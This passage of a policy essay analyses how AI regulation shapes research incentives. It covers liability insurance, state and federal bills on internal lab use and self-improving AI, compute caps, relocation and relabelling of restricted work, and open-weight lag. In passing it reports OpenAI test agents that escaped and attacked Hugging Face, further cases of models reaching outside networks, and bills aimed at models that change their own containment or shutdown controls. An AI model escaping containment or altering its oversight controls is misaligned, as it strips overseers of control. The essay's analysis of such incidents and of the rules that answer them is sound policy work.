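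The Future of Life Institute complains that large developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the underlying model. Another Senate bill would make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability*. Such a rule could stop model makers from relying on their customers to do the safety work.

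Insurance could partly solve the problem of developers that can't pay. If the law required a developer to insure itself against the full €500 million of harm, a well-informed insurer would charge at least €50 million for the risky agent and €10 million for the safer one. The developer would then choose the safer agent even if it had almost no money of its own.

Insurers may be unable to set such prices. They have few past claims to learn from, and one flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of customers at once, in which case the usual method of spreading risk would fail. Galasso and Luo note that insurance for a new technology may be poorly developed or not exist. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies.

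Supporters of strict liability could reply that a product nobody will insure may be too dangerous to release. But insurers also avoid risks because they don't understand them, so requiring insurance could keep out small developers with fairly safe products, while large ones relied on their own money. In the US nuclear power industry, each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all operators share the cost of a larger accident up to a limit of roughly $16 billion. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a reason to care about the others' safety. Limiting total payments would make the risk insurable, but developers would again have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

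In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that courts should award extra damages when a modest accident came from the same kind of failure that could have caused an uninsurable one. A developer whose agents escaped from a test and did little damage might then pay for the disaster they could have caused. Courts would have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen, which is about as hard for a judge as for an insurer. But the developer would pay while it still had the money, and early enough to change how it trained the next model.

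## Limits on using AI inside AI laboratories

An AI developer can use a model internally to write code, run experiments and help train its successor. A rule against releasing the model prevents the company from selling it but allows this internal use, so the company may still have good reason to build it.

Suppose a developer expects its next general-purpose model to bring in €1.6 billion from customers and to be worth another €1.4 billion in-house, mostly because it would speed up work on the following model. If the government bars the model from the market, the developer loses 53% of the expected value instead of all of it. Under the earlier formula, research effort falls by 53% if the elasticity e is 1 and by 17% if e is 0.25. If the model costs €1 billion to train, the developer still goes ahead because the in-house value exceeds that cost.

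But that €1.4 billion depends on later sales. A laboratory gains little from developing its next model faster if it expects the government to block that model's release too. A permanent ban on releasing models above some level of ability would therefore also reduce the value of internal use, while a temporary or case-by-case ban would mostly preserve it.

Internal use can also do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from a test inside OpenAI, which had not sold them to any customer. OpenAI later admitted to 79 more cases in which it had lost control of a model or a model had reached outside networks, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). A rule about release would not have prevented these incidents.

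### Claude Mythos, April to November 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking skills. The model could find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in networks thought to be highly secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). Anthropic gave access mainly to technology and security companies, which could use the model to repair their own software.

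Two months later, on 12 June, the US government used export-control powers to forbid Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes it as a Mythos-class model and says that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw it from the public entirely. The Commerce Department also restricted access to Mythos 5, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (Office of Rep. Lieu). By November Anthropic was again offering a model of this kind to everyone, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

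Anthropic's decision in April applied to people outside the company. The June order may have applied to some of Anthropic's staff, if it covered foreign nationals who worked there, but American employees could presumably keep using the model for research.

Anthropic's use of AI in its own research grew quickly while the company kept one of its strongest models from the public and the government restricted another. In August, AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The figure covers all of Anthropic's systems, so it does not show how much Mythos contributed.

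The episode is good evidence that a laboratory can build a capability and benefit from it without general release. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because Anthropic decided to hold the model back after training it and may have expected to sell it when training began. A company that knew from the start that it could never sell a model might have spent less on it.

### Which laws reach inside the laboratory

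California and New York have laws that nominally cover internal use. Both apply to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and place most of their duties on large developers, which California defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must also publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of state laws with a federal draft, indicates that the frameworks required by SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover decisions about internal use.

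It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers purely internal use, which Pistillo treats as an open question. One explanatory clause, recital 97, exempts a model that its developer uses for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A laboratory could argue that AI research is such a process, but a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the laboratory's next product.

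| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Disputed |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and send the state summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Publish a framework | Assess and reduce systemic risks, if the Act applies |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
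| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

None of these laws limits how much AI research a laboratory may hand over to AI. The two state laws mainly require developers to describe what they do. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that covers its practices only in cursory and general terms. Writing such a document costs almost nothing compared with training a model, so the requirement gives the company little reason to change what it builds.

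The reports may matter more as evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on SB 53, argues that the law is meant to generate information for later policy. The paper adds that California will have to respond to the new problems that self-improving AI could create.

### Bills that treat AI research as a restricted use

Several proposals from autumn 2026 would go further and limit the research itself. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, plans a federal ban on self-improving AI, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for the state in November, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). State senators Josh Becker and Jerry McNerney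 introduced bills on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act | Models that improve themselves, or that change their own goals, containment or shutdown controls, until an agency approves | A new federal agency that licenses training and deployment | Planned in late September, when Khanna had shared a summary |
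| Newsom's recommendations | The development and use of self-improvement, up to a cap | The state, which could also order emergency shutdowns | Recommendations only |
| Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act | The share of computing power spent on self-improvement, and how soon a laboratory may use a new model to train others | California's Office of Emergency Services | Introduced |
| McNerney's bill | All development of self-improvement technology, for a time | Outside evaluators would watch AI development continuously, under a companion bill | Introduced |

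Khanna's plan has the harshest penalties. Employees who disable safeguards, activity logs or shutdown switches could face criminal charges, as could anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. The new agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

Becker says his bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, but he has not named them. The laboratories would report each month how much computing power goes to safety and how much to advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports. The first news accounts give no figure for the cap.

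These accounts also differ on when the limits would start. The first describes a cap and a waiting period for companies, both adjusted every quarter by the emergency services office. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) instead describes powers that the office could use only after a finding that AI is advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. A cap from the first day would affect laboratories' plans immediately, while a conditional cap would affect them only to the extent that laboratories expected the state to use it, which is the uncertainty that q represents in the formula.

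The bills have some political support. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring Becker's bill, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on Newsom's recommendations when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Congress could still override state laws. A bipartisan draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended for three years any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. That would almost certainly have included a limit on how laboratories train models. The main federal proposals of early December would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

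### Why a cap does not depend on revenue

A use ban makes research less profitable and relies on the company to cut back in response. Becker's cap would directly limit the computing power that the research uses. Suppose a laboratory spends 40% of its computing power on automated AI research and the cap is 20%. The laboratory would have to halve that work, however valuable it is. To get the same reduction by lowering the laboratory's expected revenue, a government would have to cut that revenue by half if e is 1, and by 94% if e is 0.25.

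The cap also avoids the problem with general-purpose models, because a limit on the laboratory's own computers works the same no matter how many sectors the company sells to.

The waiting period would slow research in a different way, but the delay would be shorter than the wait itself. Suppose a new model does research twice as fast as the old one, and its successor takes six months of the new model's work. If the laboratory has to wait two months before using the new model, the old one can do one month's worth of that work during the wait, so the successor takes seven months instead of six.

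These are still formally rules on where a company may use AI, but the use they restrict is AI development. The usual argument for regulating use, that it leaves developers free to build, therefore does not apply, and Perault's argument about hammers gives no reason to support Becker's bill.

The cap would control the pace of research more directly than its direction. A laboratory could still build a model that excels at AI research, because much of that skill is programming well and completing long tasks, which customers pay for anyway. Khanna's ban comes closer to forbidding a capability, since it would apply to the models themselves.

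### Telling self-improvement from ordinary programming

Newsom's office defines recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". *Trust but Verify* defines it similarly, as AI that fully automates AI research and development. Anthropic's 26% would meet neither definition, because people still supervised the work at a high level.

A laboratory could easily avoid a law that used such a definition by having one researcher approve each design for the next model, much as a manager might click "approve" on every dismissal that software recommends. The law would then apply only once a laboratory had no humans left, when it might be very late for the state to act.

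A broad definition would instead cover too much. If any AI help with building a model counted as self-improvement, the rule would apply to most of an ordinary working day at an AI laboratory. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a research group called the AI Futures Project, told a Senate subcommittee that AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

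Much of this code also has more than one purpose. If an agent finds a way to run a model at half the cost, customers get cheaper answers and researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same budget. Either benefit would be reason enough for the laboratory to do the work.

It might be more practical to look at experiments than at code. The state could count the computing power that a laboratory uses to train or test candidates for its next model in experiments that an AI system chose or designed. This would exempt routine programming. But it would still be unclear how to treat a case where an AI proposes ten experiments and a researcher picks three, and the rule would work only if laboratories kept honest records of who chose each experiment.

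### Who would measure the computing share

The effect of a cap on AI use inside a laboratory depends heavily on what counts as use. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing power. Its research agents use 2 units to plan experiments and write code, and the experiments they start use another 30. If only the agents count, their share is 2%, and a 20% cap would change nothing. If their experiments count too, the share is 32%, and the same cap would force a large cut.

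A percentage cap is also a weak limit on a fast-growing company. If the laboratory expands from 100 units to 250, a 20% cap lets its automated research grow from 20 units to 50. The state could tighten the cap at the quarterly reviews in Becker's bill, but it would have to do so repeatedly just to keep the amount of automated research constant. An absolute limit would avoid this, but it would treat small and huge laboratories alike.

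Laboratories know how they use their own computers, so outsiders would mostly be checking the companies' records. Those outsiders' independence matters, but under a new Illinois law, AI companies pay the auditors who assess them, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause the least trouble. He thinks a federal agency that could license auditors and set conflict-of-interest rules could do better. California is creating its own framework for independent evaluators and a register of AI auditors. Khanna would put auditors inside every leading laboratory and have them report directly to the new agency. Becker says the cost of independent evaluation is still undecided.

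A federal bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the government measure AI use inside laboratories without limiting it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, could request developers' internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and the methods behind those estimates. Government measurement has some support in the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a leading developer's blueprint that would have the same centre measure recursive self-improvement.

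A common measure of automation would help even without a cap, because laboratories now report different things. Anthropic reports the share of research work that AI does with little supervision. GovAI notes that OpenAI reports its systems routinely completing research tasks that would take its staff days. Google DeepMind has reported the share of code changes that need a person. A regulator can't tell from these figures which laboratory has automated the most, let alone whether any has passed 20%.

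### What a laboratory would do instead

A cap on automated research would free computing power for other work. The laboratory in the example above, which had to cut automated research from 40% to 20% of its computing power, could use the freed fifth to serve customers, run experiments that people designed or train a bigger model. A bigger model might well be more capable, in which case the cap would have shifted the laboratory's effort from better methods to greater scale, and slowed progress by less than the cut in automated research implies.

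The laboratory would also want to get more from the automated research it could still do. It might run smaller experiments and choose them more carefully. Planning takes little computing power compared with the experiments, so the laboratory would have more reason to build AI with good research judgement, one of the skills that full self-improvement would require.

If safety research is exempt from the cap, laboratories have a reason to do more of it, but also to classify other work as safety research. For example, training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could defend calling it either safety research or product development. If the cap covers all automated research, it would slow safety research too. Becker's bill might compensate for this by letting the emergency services office require laboratories to devote a percentage of their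 computing power to reducing risk.

If only five laboratories face a cap, other developers gain an advantage until the state adds them to the list, and the five might move some of the work abroad.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

A cap can slow progress only as much as automated research was speeding it up, and the evidence on the size of that speed-up conflicts. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and greater organisational investment.

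AI could write most of a company's code without making its research much faster. Suppose developing a model takes 100 days, with 30 spent programming and 70 spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. AI that programs ten times as fast would reduce the total to 73 days, and even instant programming would reduce it only to 70.

In an interview published on 29 November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

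Part of the disagreement may be about definitions, since Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps to build its successors, which is a much looser idea than AI that builds them alone. He may also have been describing newer work. The October report is probably the better guide to the size of the effect up to then, because it compared progress with an earlier trend. But it is little help in judging what has happened since, and Anthropic's figures show that a laboratory's practice can change a lot in a few months.

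Opinions about the future differ even more. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, found experts divided over how far AI research could be automated. GovAI argues that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands, and might compress years of progress into months. Kokotajlo sees about a 50% chance that companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028.

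The effect of a cap depends heavily on how much automated research speeds up a laboratory. If the gain in speed is proportional to the computing power used for automated research, halving that computing power would slow a laboratory by about 5% where automated research had made it 10% faster, and by about a third where it had made it three times as fast. Laboratories would therefore have the most reason to resist or evade a cap when it would slow them most.

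This favours setting up the measurements early, while a cap would still burden laboratories little. Bullock makes the related point that government agencies in general cannot build the expertise for complex regulation in days or months. A conditional limit, as in the second account of Becker's bill, would spare laboratories the burden of a cap as long as AI accelerated their work only a little. But the state would have to notice a change quickly. Anthropic went from 1% to 26% in five months, less time than two of the bill's quarterly reviews would cover.

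## Relocation, relabelling and non-compliance

With a market-size elasticity of 0.25, the ban on mood-reading software cut research effort in the start-up's field by 27%. Some of that work may continue where the rule doesn't apply, or under another name, so the net effect is smaller:

net reduction = effort removed × (1 − share that reappears)

If 60% of the lost work reappears, the net fall is 27% × 0.4, or about 11%. Suppose that progress is proportional to effort and that the field would have needed five years to finish the capability without the ban. The ban then delays the capability by about seven months, compared with about 22 months if none of the lost work reappeared.

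The share can also be negative. If companies not subject to the rule also cut their research, by 20% of the original loss, the net fall is about 32%.

When developers expect customers to ignore a ban, the probability q that the rule binds is already lower, so they cut less research. Counting the same illegal use again as leakage would exaggerate its effect.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of activity moves elsewhere under an AI rule, and estimates from other fields vary widely. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) reviewed models of climate policies that cover only some countries. In those models, an average of about 14% of the emissions avoided in the covered countries reappeared elsewhere. *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (Wilson, 2009) found that nearly all the extra research a US state attracted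 with tax credits came at the expense of other states. Moving a research team to the next state is much easier than moving a steelworks abroad, and AI research is probably more like the research team.

### Driverless trucks in California and Texas

For years California let companies test driverless cars but banned autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from its public roads. The ban covered testing as well as commercial use, so it put more pressure on developers to leave than a rule on use alone would have.

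Texas had created a legal route for autonomous trucks in 2017. Three companies with Californian roots, Kodiak, Aurora and Gatik, took their truck testing there, according to Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Companies Are Leaving California For Texas*. Aurora cited the volume of public roads as well as the friendly regulation (Air Freight News, *Self-driving startup Aurora expands public-road testing to Texas*). Some of the testing in Texas would therefore have happened anyway and does not count as leakage.

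The ban does not seem to have stopped the technology from reaching customers. Aurora began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025. At about the time California opened its roads, a large carrier announced plans to own 500 of Aurora's trucks, according to ABC7's *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*.

California lifted the ban on 28 April 2026, after a process that began in August 2024. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one, covering 500,000 miles in each phase before it can apply to operate commercially (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Ten trucks that each drive 100,000 miles a year would need six months per phase.

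Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that a safety driver must stay behind the wheel, and that the trucks may use roads with speed limits of 25 mph or below only on a direct route between destinations. Kodiak's first tests took place mostly around its office in Mountain View, California. The company had evidently kept a base in the state while it tested elsewhere, so the ban relocated its truck testing but not its whole business.

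The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued on 5 August to have the new rules repealed. The union argues that the state failed to study the economic impact properly or give enough weight to the danger to other road users. Despite the lawsuit, Kodiak's trucks were hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver in late September, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026).

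Trucks were well suited to relocation because Texas offered both a place to test and a large market. By contrast, a company that moved its work to escape an EU ban would still lose its European customers. Work can also shift to an exempt sector without leaving the country, such as military systems in the EU. Foreign partners can keep a project going, as they did for some American stem-cell researchers.

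### How long a national restriction holds

Restricted AI work often doesn't need to move, because developers in other countries are already doing it. Many of them release open-weight models, which no government can recall.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

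The gap grows between releases and shrinks when a new open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. An average is therefore a better guide than any single day. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the average at four months for January to May 2026.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In October 2026 the top open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

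An open model can do real damage even while it trails the leading models. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Suppose a government keeps a new closed model from the public because it is good at hacking, and an open model matches it six months later. The restriction has delayed public access to that capability by about six months. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies partly so that they could repair their software first, and six months is enough time to fix a lot of software. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far in calling the debate moot.

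A rule that slows a country's developers, such as a cap on automated research, lasts longer than one that stops them, because their lead over foreign developers shrinks each month only by the progress they lose to the rule. If they slow by 25% and foreign developers keep their pace, a three-month lead disappears in 12 months.

| Slowdown of the leading country's developers | Time until others catch up from 3 months behind | Time until others catch up from 6.5 months behind |
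|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 months | 65 months |
| 25% | 12 months | 26 months |
| 100% | 3 months | 6.5 months |

After that, the restriction would still affect which country led, but would have much less influence on which capabilities existed.

These times could be too short because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Followers also learn from leaders, for example by training on the outputs of a closed model. If a government stopped the leaders from releasing their models, the followers would have less to copy and might slow down too. But foreign companies might invest more if a restriction removed their strongest competitors.

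Open models weaken some rules more than others. A hospital banned from using AI to write doctors' notes cannot avoid the ban by downloading an open Chinese model, because the ban applies whatever model it uses. Open models are a bigger problem when a rule applies only to developers or sellers, or when the people it is meant to stop are criminals.

### When one market's rule spreads abroad

A strict rule in a large market can affect products sold elsewhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" because the European Union often causes it. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market, a government able to enforce strict rules, and customers who can't easily move away. Companies must also find it impractical or too expensive to make one version for that market and another for everyone else.

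That last condition is often missing for AI. Suppose a feature would earn a company €30 million a year outside the EU. If a separate EU version costs €10 million a year to maintain, the company will remove the feature only in the EU. If it costs €50 million, the company will remove the feature everywhere or leave the EU market. Switching off a feature by country is usually cheap, but training a second large model is expensive.

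Companies have withheld AI features and models from the EU. In June 2024 Apple said it would not launch Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU that year, and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it released some that September, the licence excluded people and companies based in the EU.

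Both companies built the capability and sold or released it elsewhere, as Tesla did with the fuller version of its driving software. Neither was responding to a ban on a particular use of AI, and a company may withhold a feature partly to pressure regulators. The cases show how easily a developer can separate markets, but they are weaker evidence of how much a rule costs the developer.

Other changes have reached users everywhere. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. Before the service returned four weeks later, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting to keep their conversations out of its training data. It also offered Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their personal data and added an age check in Italy. OpenAI said it had been working on the worldwide setting for months, so the block may have affected when it was released more than whether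 it was built.

The case of the chatbot Grok is closer to a use ban. In January 2026, after people had used Grok to undress women and children in photographs, regulators in several countries opened investigations. The social network X then said it had stopped the Grok account, for users worldwide, from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It blocked the generation of such pictures, which is almost the same capability, only where they were illegal.

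The Brussels effect should be strongest for rules that change how a developer trains its shared model. If a company trains an image model to refuse requests for intimate pictures so that it can sell the model in Europe, it may as well keep that training in the version it sells in Brazil. A company that sells mood-reading software has no similar reason to stop selling it to Brazilian employers, since it can refuse European employers one contract at a time.

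### The same capability under another name

Illinois's 2025 law on AI therapy does not cover self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. A company could therefore describe a chatbot as a wellness companion, remove the word "therapy" from its advertising and change little else. Whether a court would accept this depends partly on what the chatbot does in conversation.

US medical regulators draw a similar line. The Food and Drug Administration generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone, so a company may say its app helps people manage stress. If it says the app treats an anxiety disorder, the app may need authorisation as a medical device. Woebot, a company that had tried to get a chatbot authorised as a treatment, shut down its app in June 2025. Its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the agency's requirements. A rule based on what companies claim can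 thus drive out a company that seeks approval for a treatment, while general chatbots continue to have much the same conversations.

Having a person sign off on a program's decisions can be another form of relabelling. The US health insurer Cigna used a simple program to identify claims in which a test did not match the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the refusals, often in batches. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so a rule that required only a doctor's signature would have changed very little. California's SB 947 requires more than a signature, but only when an employer relies primarily on software.

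Relabelling sometimes takes research. Dan Burk, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, uses the term "perverse innovation" for inventions that obey the text of a rule but defeat its purpose. *Perverse Innovation* (2016) treats these inventions as a predictable result of regulating technology, because a rule that makes one design illegal also makes it profitable to invent around the rule. For example, chemists create designer drugs by slightly altering a banned molecule, then sell the new version, which has a similar effect but is not yet banned.

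The EU's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions does not extend to written text, so a software company could transcribe employees' calls, delete the recordings and estimate their anger from the words alone. Lawyers might disagree about whether this complies, since the text came from speech. If it does, the ban would have shifted research from analysing voices to analysing text, and the employer would still have an estimate of which workers were angry.

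Perverse innovation is a problem for anyone who wants to use rules to steer research, because patents and spending would show a real change of direction even though the harm remained. The change would look like the one that followed the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and only testing what the new product does would reveal the difference.

### Ignoring the rule

A New York City law on hiring algorithms has been in force since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test them for racial and sex bias every year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools. The law doesn't forbid using a tool that turns out to be biased, although anti-discrimination laws still apply.

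In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search 391 employers' websites as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, which covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if, for example, the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Employers make that judgement themselves and do not have to publish it. The researchers therefore call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell an exempt company from one that is breaking the law.

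Enforcement did little to resolve the doubt. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. A full year of use could cost an employer almost $550,000. But if the chance of being fined that much is 1%, the expected cost is about $5,500, and an employer that considered only money would not pay $20,000 for an audit. Software vendors would then have little reason to make their tools less biased, since customers would buy them either way.

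Some police have also got around bans on facial recognition through outside agencies. The Washington Post reported in *These cities bar facial recognition tech. Police still found ways to access it* (2024) that officers in Austin, Texas, received results from at least 13 face searches by a neighbouring force after their city banned the technology in 2020. San Francisco's police had asked outside agencies for at least five searches since that city's ban. The San Francisco department said the requests were unauthorised and produced no matches.

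These numbers are tiny, although they include only the searches reporters could find in records. The effect on developers is probably even smaller. A vendor that loses Austin as a customer may keep the neighbouring town's contract, but a few searches run there for Austin don't replace the lost sale. The workaround weakened the protection residents expected from the ban more than it restored the market for the software.

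### A model that nobody uses

All these forms of leakage assume that someone keeps using the restricted capability. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a "Poisoned Apple" effect, in which a new model changes the outcome even though nobody uses it.

In the main example, Alice and Bob each choose an AI model to bargain for them over a sum of money. A regulator sets the rules of the negotiation, such as how much each side knows, to make the result as fair as possible. With four models available, the regulator finds rules that give Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50, for a fairness score of 1.00.

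Then Alice releases a fifth model, which either side may use. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would use it and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator can instead switch to rules under which neither side wants the new model and fairness is 0.990. But the new rules favour Alice, who now gets 0.52 while Bob gets 0.46. Alice has gained from releasing a model that nobody uses, because the regulator changed the rules to deter her from using it.

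The researchers looked for this pattern in more than 50,000 simulated releases, using results from 13 language models in bargaining, trading and persuasion games. A new model often helped one side and hurt the other. In some settings, roughly three in ten of these cases were Poisoned Apples.

In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, letting the regulator ban one model raised the rate of the problem from 25.0% to 40.6%. The regulator's best response to a release was sometimes to change the rules and ban a different model, which gave an unused model more ways to influence the outcome. The rate fell once the regulator could ban enough models to remove most of the threats.

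If something similar happens in real markets, a developer could profit from a capability that no customer will ever use. The developer would then still have a reason to build it, even if a rule removed all the revenue from using it. This inference goes beyond the study's result, because Shapira and colleagues do not model how developers decide what to build or release.

Shapira and colleagues describe their work as a controlled test and do not claim the effect has occurred in a real market. Their setup has only two parties, who don't learn over time, and a regulator who knows how every model would perform under every set of rules. The simulated regulator can also change its rules freely, and in the example it does so to gain 0.014 on a fairness score. California took 20 months to revise its truck rules, and few regulators would repeat that process for such a small gain. The effect is more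 plausible where a platform sets the rules, because an online marketplace can change its terms overnight.

### What reduces leakage

Joint rules make relocation less attractive because they leave fewer places to go. If a second large market adopted the ban on mood-reading software and the share of work that reappeared fell from 60% to 20%, the net reduction would rise from about 11% to about 22%.

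The Montreal Protocol is the best historical evidence, since it restricted trade with countries that did not join and research on substitutes grew strongly. But the effect of the trade measures is hard to separate from that of the rest of the agreement. Branger and Quirion offer a cleaner comparison, although it comes from models of future policy. In those models, average carbon leakage fell from 14% to 6% when the countries with a climate policy also charged for the carbon in imports. The equivalent for AI would be to apply the same rule to domestic and foreign products, as the EU's AI Act does for systems sold or used in the EU. That protects the domestic market but does not affect what a foreign company sells in its own country.

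Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that restrictions broad enough to hold back AI's effect on the whole economy would generally need "lasting global coordination". They doubt this is feasible, because the rewards for defecting would be large and training a given model keeps getting cheaper. A ban on one unpopular use gives countries less reason to defect, so an agreement among a few large markets might be enough to make most research on that use unprofitable.

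Relabelling is harder when a rule defines products by what they do. The United Kingdom took this approach to designer drugs in 2016, when it banned the supply of almost any substance that affects the mind, with exceptions for things like alcohol and caffeine. A Home Office review in 2018 found that open sales in shops had largely ended. Street dealers took over much of the supply, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people. The broad definition closed the legal loophole, but a definition can do little to stop illegal sales.

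For AI, such a definition might cover any chatbot that regularly responds to symptoms of mental illness with treatment techniques, whatever its maker calls it. Regulators would then need a way to test for that behaviour, which is difficult for general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues explain that a task-specific system has a known job and set of inputs, so different evaluators can repeat the same test. A general-purpose model has neither, and its benchmark score may be a poor guide to how it behaves with real users. It would be more practical to test the finished product in the situations the rule covers, for example with simulated patients.

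A broad definition can also cover too much. A chatbot that suggests a breathing exercise to a nervous student is using a treatment technique. If the rule covered every such exchange, developers might train their models to avoid discussing distress at all, and some people would lose help that the legislature never meant to forbid.

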